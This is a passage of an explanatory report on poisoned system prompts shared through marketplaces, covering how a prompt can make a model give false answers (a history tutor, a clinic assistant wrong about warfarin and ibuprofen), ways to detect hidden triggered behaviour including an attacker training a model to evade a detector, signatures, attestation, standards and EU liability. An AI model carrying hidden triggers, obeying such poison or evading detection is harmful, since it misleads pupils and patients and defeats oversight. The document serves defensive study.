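|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws | 100 | 100 | 82 | 89 |
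| Writing comments on code | 100 | 85 | 85 | 78 |
| Writing code, first set | 100 | 73 | 66 | 65 |
| Writing code, second set | 75 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

Each defence weakened most of the attacks, but even the best result left an attack that worked two times in five. The defences did little harm to the model's ordinary work, so an operator could reasonably use them alongside other protections. All four tasks involve programming, so the results may not apply to a tutor's factual answers, which often come with no reasoning to check.

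### Comparing answers with and without the prompt

A tester can also compare answers from the same model, instead of looking for something wrong in the prompt, the question or the answer as in the tests described so far. The tester asks each question twice, once with the suspect prompt and once with a plain prompt or none, and examines the questions where the answers disagree. If the model names Amundsen without the tutor prompt and Scott with it, the prompt probably caused the change.

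Comparing a model's answers under two prompts removes two of the difficulties with spot checks. The tester doesn't need an answer key to notice that two answers differ, and mistakes that the model makes under both prompts don't show up as differences. The method can also reveal a slant in answers to questions that have no correct answer. If an assistant recommends a certain company in 50% of conversations with the suspect prompt and 30% without it, about 95 conversations of each sort would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

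A user of a hosted assistant could do the same without seeing the prompt if they knew which model the assistant ran on and had separate access to that model.

A poisoned prompt can make a model much less accurate on the target questions. In Pham and Le's quiz tests, DeepSeek scored 100 on these questions with no system prompt and with the ordinary one, but 28 with the poisoned prompts. The difference would be smaller for facts the model knows less well.

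Harmless prompts also change answers, which makes the effects of poison hard to spot. On the benign quiz questions, 65% of Qwen2.5's answers matched the reference exactly with no system prompt, but only 49% did with the harmless hand-written prompt, so at least 16% of its answers changed, if only in wording. In a test of 30,000 questions, that would be about 4,900 differences, with about three caused by the poison. Finding those few among so many harmless differences is the same problem as finding a few poisoned prompts among many harmless ones.

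Some of the harmless differences are improvements. For example, the sentence in Claude's system prompt that names the current president corrects an answer. Someone still has to decide which of two answers is true, but only for questions where they differ.

Comparing the suspect tutor with several honest history tutors, instead of with no prompt, should remove many of these differences. An answer that changes under only one of five tutor prompts is more suspicious than one that changes under all of them. A tester could also ask the suspect tutor the doubtful questions in several phrasings. Under a poisoned prompt, Qwen2.5's answers about the My Lai massacre varied with the phrasing. Small models also give inconsistent answers without a poisoned prompt, so inconsistency is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove poisoning.

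None of this helps unless the target question, or one close to it, is among those tested. For prompts with a stated condition, Chen and colleagues suggest using the text to choose the questions, though they leave this to future work and report no results. A program would extract each conditional rule from the prompt and write pairs of inputs, one that meets the condition and one that doesn't. If only the first consistently led to unsafe behaviour, the prompt would go to a human reviewer. This would replace the search among 30,000 random questions with something like the ten targeted tests. It should also cause fewer false alarms than reading the prompt alone, because testing would show that a refund rule is harmless. The method wouldn't work for prompts with an unstated condition, which contain no such rule to extract.

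A method for finding behaviour hidden in a model's weights suggests another way to narrow the search. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model with a clean one. The researchers first train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on at most tens of thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models' internal activity differs.

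The tests used 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a model that had not been told about the hidden behaviours. In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. On one measure, prompts that triggered this behaviour scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and related prompts that should not trigger it scored 3.7 above. For another hidden behaviour, triggered by racist prompts, the two figures were 10.4 and 0.5. Related prompts can therefore help a tester find a hidden behaviour, but the signal is sometimes very weak.

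Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knew about it and trained the suspect model to evade it. They report that the attacker could not suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour. This test was more demanding than the one Zhang and colleagues gave their prompt reader, which assumed that the attacker reused a sentence the platform already knew.

The method would need changes before it could work on system prompts. A system prompt alters a model's internal activity on every question, so the tester would have to separate the effect of the poison from the normal effect of telling the model to be, say, a history tutor. The tester would also need the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

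Testers can look near the target even without access to the weights. Pham and Le argue that steering a model's belief about one subject inevitably changes how it treats closely related ones. If the tutor's poison spread to enough related questions to raise the affected share from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a random test would need about 3,000 questions instead of 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Pham and Le did not measure how far such errors spread, so their work doesn't show how close to the South Pole a tester's questions must be.

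## Who can verify a prompt and who answers for it

A check is useful only if the person who could run it has access to the right material and a reason to look. The people who handle the history tutor's prompt or its answers differ greatly in both access and motive.

| Party | Can inspect | Must take on trust | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and marketplace | The full text; the marketplace also sees the author's account and who downloaded the prompt | The marketplace must trust the author's intentions | Scan, label or remove the prompt, and warn people who downloaded it |
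| Operator | A downloaded prompt's text and the product's own logs | The author's intentions, and the absence of hidden effects | Read, test, edit or replace the prompt |
| User | Only the conversation | Everything about the prompt | Look an answer up elsewhere, or complain |
| Model developer | System prompts sent to its API, within the limits of its privacy terms | The operator's account of what the product is for | Train the model to refuse some instructions, and suspend accounts |

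If a school reported a poisoned tutor prompt, only the model developer could search for the same text in other operators' requests and warn them. The developer's privacy terms might forbid such a search, and copies that operators had edited would be harder to find.

The model has much less information. OpenAI notes in its 2025 Model Spec that a model used through the API cannot determine whether there is an end user other than the developer. An instruction to give a wrong answer could come from a developer testing their own software, in which case the answer would deceive nobody.

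### Why the operator comes first

Ranking the system prompt above the user protects an honest school from a pupil who tries to turn its AI tutor into an essay-writing service. It also protects a poisoned prompt from a pupil who tells the tutor to ignore any instruction to mislead him. The model receives text labelled as coming from the system prompt or the user, and the labels don't show which side is honest.

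Giving users' instructions priority over the operator's would be worse for most products, because anyone who could type into one could take it over. Operators are also easier to hold to account, because they have contracts and payment details, while a user may be anonymous. The accountability argument is weaker when an operator has downloaded the prompt, because the operator did not write it.

OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on users to do worse in an open market. Competition may discourage restrictions that users can see. But a pupil who believes the answer about Scott has no reason to switch to another tutor, so neither the school nor the prompt's author will lose users over it.

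The ranking matters only when instructions conflict, though, and a pupil who asks who first reached the South Pole rarely adds that the answer should be true. If the prompt states its condition, the model has to weigh an explicit order against the pupil's unstated expectation. Putting users first would give little protection against a prompt that leaves its condition unstated, because it contains no explicit order for the user to override. Even in Li and colleagues' experiments with openly poisoned prompts, a reminder in the user's message failed to restore accuracy.

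An operator could instead give the downloaded text less authority. OpenAI's message format lets a developer mark a passage as untrusted, and the model should then ignore any instructions in it unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority. The school could write its own short system prompt and include the downloaded one as untrusted material, telling the model to use it only for tone and lesson structure. A sentence ordering a false answer about the Pole would then have no authority. The wording could still have hidden effects, because the model processes every word, and the tutor might become less useful.

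### What developers forbid operators to do

Model developers try to ease the conflict by letting operators restrict a model but not use it against its users. OpenAI's current rules date from 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that developers and users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective under these rules, but the model should not adopt one merely because the user seems likely to like it.

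In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI also kept its red lines, which apply to every deployment. In one, it commits not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic processes. A prompt that made a model give false voting dates would plainly cross that line, though one that made it give false answers about Amundsen probably would not.

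OpenAI makes further commitments for its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. In these products, people should have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to safety, and customisation should not override anything ranked above a guideline. OpenAI encourages companies that use its API to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. On a natural reading, these commitments cover a custom GPT inside ChatGPT but not a clinic's own app built on the API.

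OpenAI has left a lot to developers, including some of the rules on lying. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, honesty toward the user was a default that developers could override within limits, for example to give an assistant a human name and personality. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that developers could also override neutrality, but that intentional deception broke OpenAI's usage policies and could lead to account penalties. Part of the protection therefore came from a contract with the developer rather than from the model's behaviour. A penalty would fall on the school, which did not know it was deceiving anyone, while the prompt's author might not even have an account.

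The 2026 edition makes honesty and transparency one of five core values, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version published in January 2026, lets operators give Claude a persona, confine it to certain tasks or have it decline certain questions, but not direct it to work against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, give basic safety information when life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but give the operator less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows.

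Under either set of rules, a model could catch a stated order to deceive. If a prompt says to tell patients that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe, the model can compare that instruction with the prohibition. It can't do this with an unstated condition. The prompt has only made a false answer more likely, and a model trained never to deceive deliberately can still give that answer, just as it gives other wrong answers by mistake. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. That might help a model question a suspicious instruction, but it is hard to see how it would help with wording whose effect even its author can't explain.

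A rule against lying works poorly against commercial slants like those in Wu and colleagues' flight-booking tests, where the harm came from selection and omission.

The new Model Spec's revised list of risks also separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users or developers. thezvi agrees that the distinction is real. A prompt downloaded from a stranger belongs in both categories.

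### What a signature can establish

Since the model can't tell who wrote its instructions, the operator has to find out before using them. Software companies already have tools for verifying where a file came from, and all of them would work on a prompt because a prompt is only a text file.

The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole text. A common function, SHA-256, turns a prompt of any length into 64 characters. If the author publishes the fingerprint $h$ of prompt $p$, the school calculates the fingerprint of the file it received, $p'$, and checks whether

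$$H(p') = h$$

Changing one letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. The school has to get $h$ from somewhere other than the download page, because anyone who can replace the file there can probably replace the fingerprint too. If a product fills in parts of the prompt, such as the date or the pupil's age, the operator has to hash the fixed template and keep a separate record of what the software inserts.

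A digital signature connects the fingerprint to a person or organisation. The author keeps a private key secret and lets anyone have the matching public key. He uses the private key to produce a signature from $h$, and the school uses the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that fingerprint. The school still needs some reason to believe the key belongs to the person named. A signature from "HistoryTeacher77" proves only that the same unknown person signed each prompt under that name, although this would help a marketplace find his other prompts if one turned out to be poisoned.

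A valid signature proves who approved the text and that it has not changed since, but not that the text can be trusted. The author of the poisoned tutor prompt could easily sign it. Amazon could have validly signed the version of its coding assistant that contained a stranger's command to delete data, because Amazon released that version itself.

A signature from someone other than the author can carry more information. A teachers' association could test the tutor and sign a statement that gives the prompt's fingerprint, the model, the questions and the results. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) recommends a test report for every application built on a language model, but warns that no set of tests can anticipate all the conditions of real use. The school would know exactly which text the association had tested, but would still have to check whether the questions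 covered the South Pole.

Pinning a version means setting the product to use one exact text instead of the author's latest version. In O'Reilly's demonstration, pinning would have protected people who had already installed the skill from later changes to the file. It does not cover anything the file fetches when it runs, and most of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious fetched code from elsewhere.

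The operator also has to pin the model, since the same prompt may have a different effect on a new one, but this is not always possible for long. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows OpenAI releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in its API in mid-November 2026 and planning to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 23 December. The tutor prompt would need retesting whenever the model changed.

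A bill of materials is a list of everything that goes into a product. For the history tutor, it would name the model, the software libraries and the prompt, with a version and fingerprint for each. If someone later found that the prompt was poisoned, every school with such a list could check in seconds whether it was using that prompt. Formats for these lists, such as CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe models and datasets, and an operator could enter a prompt as a file.

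Few operators are likely to list the prompts they use unless they have to. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face and recorded their models, datasets and libraries, but not their prompts. Only 2,008 of the applications named their models, and 308 directly mentioned their datasets. Libraries were much easier to trace because applications normally list them in a file that the installation software reads. A list of prompts would probably be more complete if the product could not start without it.

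### Publishing a prompt and proving that it is running

All these tools help the operator, who has the prompt file. A pupil using the tutor, or anyone else using a hosted assistant, doesn't have the file and so can't use the tools to check it.

An operator can give users some of the same protection by publishing the system prompt. Anyone can then look for a stated condition, and if the operator uses a site that records every change, outsiders can see when a sentence appeared. After the edit of May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts in this way. Reading a published prompt would not reveal an unstated condition, but outsiders could test the prompt by running it on the same model.

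Users must also trust that the published prompt is the one in use. A dishonest operator could publish a clean prompt and run a different one, and an employee who bypassed review could change the live prompt without updating the public copy. Asking the assistant for its prompt isn't a reliable check, because the model may refuse or make up an answer.

Remote attestation is a method by which a computer proves to someone elsewhere what software it is running. It depends on a processor with a protected area and a signing key that the manufacturer built in. For a system prompt it could work like this:

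1. The operator publishes the prompt's fingerprint, and outsiders publish or inspect the code of the server program that will handle it.
2. When the server starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of that program.
3. For each conversation, the program calculates the fingerprint of the system prompt it is about to give the model.
4. The processor signs a statement containing both fingerprints and a random number from the user's device, which prevents the server from reusing an old statement.
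5. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the published ones.

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests on its own servers, so that a customer's device sends data only to servers running software that Apple has published for inspection. Proving which prompt was in use would require measuring the prompt as well.

A hardware-backed proof of which prompt is running could help with hosted assistants whose makers want to keep their prompts private. An auditor could read and test the secret text and publish only its fingerprint, and users could confirm that the audited version was running. The company that runs the model would have to cooperate, because an operator who rents a model through an API doesn't control the computer it runs on. Users would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The proof covers only what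 the program measures. The February 2025 edit to Grok affected how it treated search results, and a proof of the main prompt would not cover a separate file of search instructions.

Even a perfect verification system would prove only which prompt is running. If the author poisoned the tutor's prompt before the audit and the auditor missed it, every pupil would receive valid proof that the tutor was running the audited prompt, even though that prompt was poisoned.

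### Prompts in security standards

Security standards affect whether a buyer asks for any of this. OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes a widely used list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, matched the 2025 edition with CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Three of the ten risks bear on a poisoned prompt:

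| OWASP risk | How Singh and colleagues describe it | Matching weaknesses in MITRE's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromised plugins, APIs or dependencies | Using functions from an untrusted source; downloading code without checking its integrity |
| Data and model poisoning | Corrupted data and backdoors | Failing to verify that data is authentic; failing to verify a signature properly |
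| Misinformation | Deceptive or misleading content | None |

The history tutor is both a supply-chain problem, because the school got it from someone else, and a misinformation problem, because it misleads the pupil. All four weaknesses in the table concern where something came from or whether anyone altered it. The tutor might pass every check of its origin and integrity, because its real author poisoned it and nobody has changed it since. Singh and colleagues found no entry in MITRE's catalogue for the misinformation harm itself.

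OWASP's prompt injection category has been matched with several weaknesses, including one that MITRE wrote for language models. That weakness covers products that put outside data into a prompt so that the model can't tell it apart from the developer's instructions. With a downloaded system prompt, the outside data is the developer's instructions, so the software has no boundary between the two to enforce.

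OWASP came closer to the problem in a separate list for AI agents, published in December 2025. Its examples of supply-chain vulnerabilities include agents loading outside prompt templates that contain hidden instructions. The list recommends keeping prompts under version control and having colleagues review them. This is a clear advance on the research of 2024, when Hu and colleagues listed twelve supply-chain risks, from data selection to user feedback, without mentioning shared prompts. Review would help most when the reviewer can recognise the harmful sentence.

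The 2024 profile of generative AI risks from NIST, the American standards agency, includes poor vetting of third-party components, and gives datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries as examples. An organisation that follows the profile could reasonably vet downloaded prompts too, but it might not think to, because the examples don't include them. Singh and colleagues propose adding "prompt integrity protection" to such frameworks, which would protect against tampering more than against dishonest prompt authors.

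### Responsibility under European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties mainly to providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have it developed, and supply it under their own name. Deployers use a system in their work. A school that builds a tutor on a commercial model and offers it under the school's name could be both. The Act has no separate category for someone who writes a system prompt.

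For high-risk systems, the Act requires the provider and anyone who supplies tools, services or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A prompt might count as a component, but that reading is untested. Suppliers who make such components publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and many shared prompts cost nothing. Providers must also protect high-risk systems against data poisoning, model poisoning and manipulated inputs. The Act doesn't list poisoned system prompts among these threats, but its wording could cover them.

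A plain history tutor is unlikely to be high-risk, unless the school also uses it to grade pupils or decide on admissions. The Act's ban on manipulation applies more widely, to systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A lie about Amundsen would not meet that standard, but a lie about a medicine could. Even then, the clinic that put the system into service would have had no deceptive purpose, and the prompt's author, who had one, might not have put any AI system into service. How the ban applies when one party intends the deception and another deploys the system is also untested.

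The new Product Liability Directive concerns compensation. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Software now counts as a product, and an intangible item built into a product can count as a component.

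Whether a prompt is software is an open question. The Directive's introductory text excludes information, the content of digital files such as e-books, and the mere source code of software from the definition of a product. A system prompt is ordinary prose, so it could count as information, but it also controls how a product behaves, as software does. An injured patient might avoid the question by suing over the whole assistant, which is software whether or not the prompt is.

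The defendant could still argue that the harm came from information. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper printed a remedy for rheumatic pain that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held, under the old directive, that inaccurate health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A court might treat a chatbot's false answer as a malfunction, because software generates the advice for each user. No court has yet decided this under the new rules.

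If a court did accept the claim, the clinic would be an obvious defendant. Under the Directive, a manufacturer includes anyone who puts their name on a product made by others or develops a product for their own use. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, unless the component is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In that case, a manufacturer who built the component into a commercial product would alone be liable for it. The model's developer could argue that the defect was in the design of the clinic's assistant, not in the model.

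The marketplace has more protection. An online platform is liable under the Directive only in limited cases, such as when it leads an ordinary consumer to believe that it supplied the product. A false statement about polar exploration isn't illegal, and even when content is illegal, the EU's Digital Services Act generally shields hosts from liability if they didn't know about it and act quickly once they do.

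The Directive also limits claims to death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data. A pupil who is given the wrong explorer's name has no claim under it, and neither does a traveller who overpays for a sponsored flight. For other losses, people have to rely on contract law, consumer law or national rules on negligence. The European Commission withdrew a proposal for common rules on fault-based claims involving AI in 2025.

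The change to the rules on evidence may help victims most. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the court can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. A patient could then obtain the system prompt and the logs, which users normally cannot see. Reading the prompt would reveal the poisoning condition if it is stated there; otherwise, an expert would have to show that the model answered correctly under a different prompt.

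### A clinic that adopts a downloaded prompt

Suppose a clinic downloads a prompt for a health-information assistant and offers the assistant to patients on its website. With this prompt, the model answers most questions well but wrongly tells patients that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
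|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt, or have another model read it | A sentence about the two drugs | An effect that no sentence states |
| Compare the fingerprint and signature with the author's | Changes made after the author signed | Poison from the author |
| Pin the prompt and the model | Later changes to either | Anything wrong on the first day |
| Ask a pharmacist's questions with and without the prompt | Wrong answers to those questions, whether or not the condition is stated | Other questions, and wordings that only patients use |
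| Review a sample of real conversations | Errors in use, including the model's own | Harm to patients who have already read the answer |
| Send questions about combining drugs to a pharmacist | Nothing, but the model no longer answers them | Questions that the routing software fails to recognise |

The pharmacist's questions are the strongest test here, because a clinic can predict fairly well which errors would hurt patients. Fifty common medicines form 1,225 pairs. Asking about each pair in ten phrasings makes 12,250 questions, or 24,500 answers if the clinic runs them with both the downloaded prompt and a plain one. GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process), according to Releasebot's copy of OpenAI's notes. If a typical prompt and question total roughly 530 tokens, the input would cost about $13, and the model's output would cost extra.

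The pharmacist's time would cost far more. If the two prompts led to different verdicts on 3% of the pairs, the pharmacist would have about 37 to look up. The clinic should run the test with its own name, opening hours and rules already added to the prompt, since those additions could change the result. It should repeat the test when it moves to a new model.

OpenAI began offering settings for healthcare products through its API on 24 November 2026. According to Releasebot, models with these settings can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find. A careful patient could check the citations, but a poisoned system prompt could still influence how the model selected and summarised the evidence. OpenAI also states that the settings do not replace professional medical judgement, which leaves that judgement to the clinic.

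Reviewing conversations is slower. If 40 patients a year ask about the two drugs and the clinic reviews a random 5% of all conversations, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of the 40. But on average, about 20 patients would have asked by the time a reviewer saw the first case. Sending such questions to a pharmacist protects patients from the start. Separate software should pick out these questions, because a model doing so would be running under the same poisoned prompt.

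If a patient were injured, the clinic's records would matter almost as much as its tests. If the clinic had kept the prompt's fingerprint, version and test results, it could show which text was running and how it had checked that text. This could help against a negligence claim, but much less under the Product Liability Directive, where care is not a defence. The prompt's author might be an unknown person with a deleted account.

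The clinic could avoid relying on him by writing the prompt itself. A few hundred words would cover what the assistant is for, how it should address patients and when it should refer them to staff. The pharmacist's questions would still be worth asking, since a model can be wrong about warfarin even when its prompt has not been poisoned.
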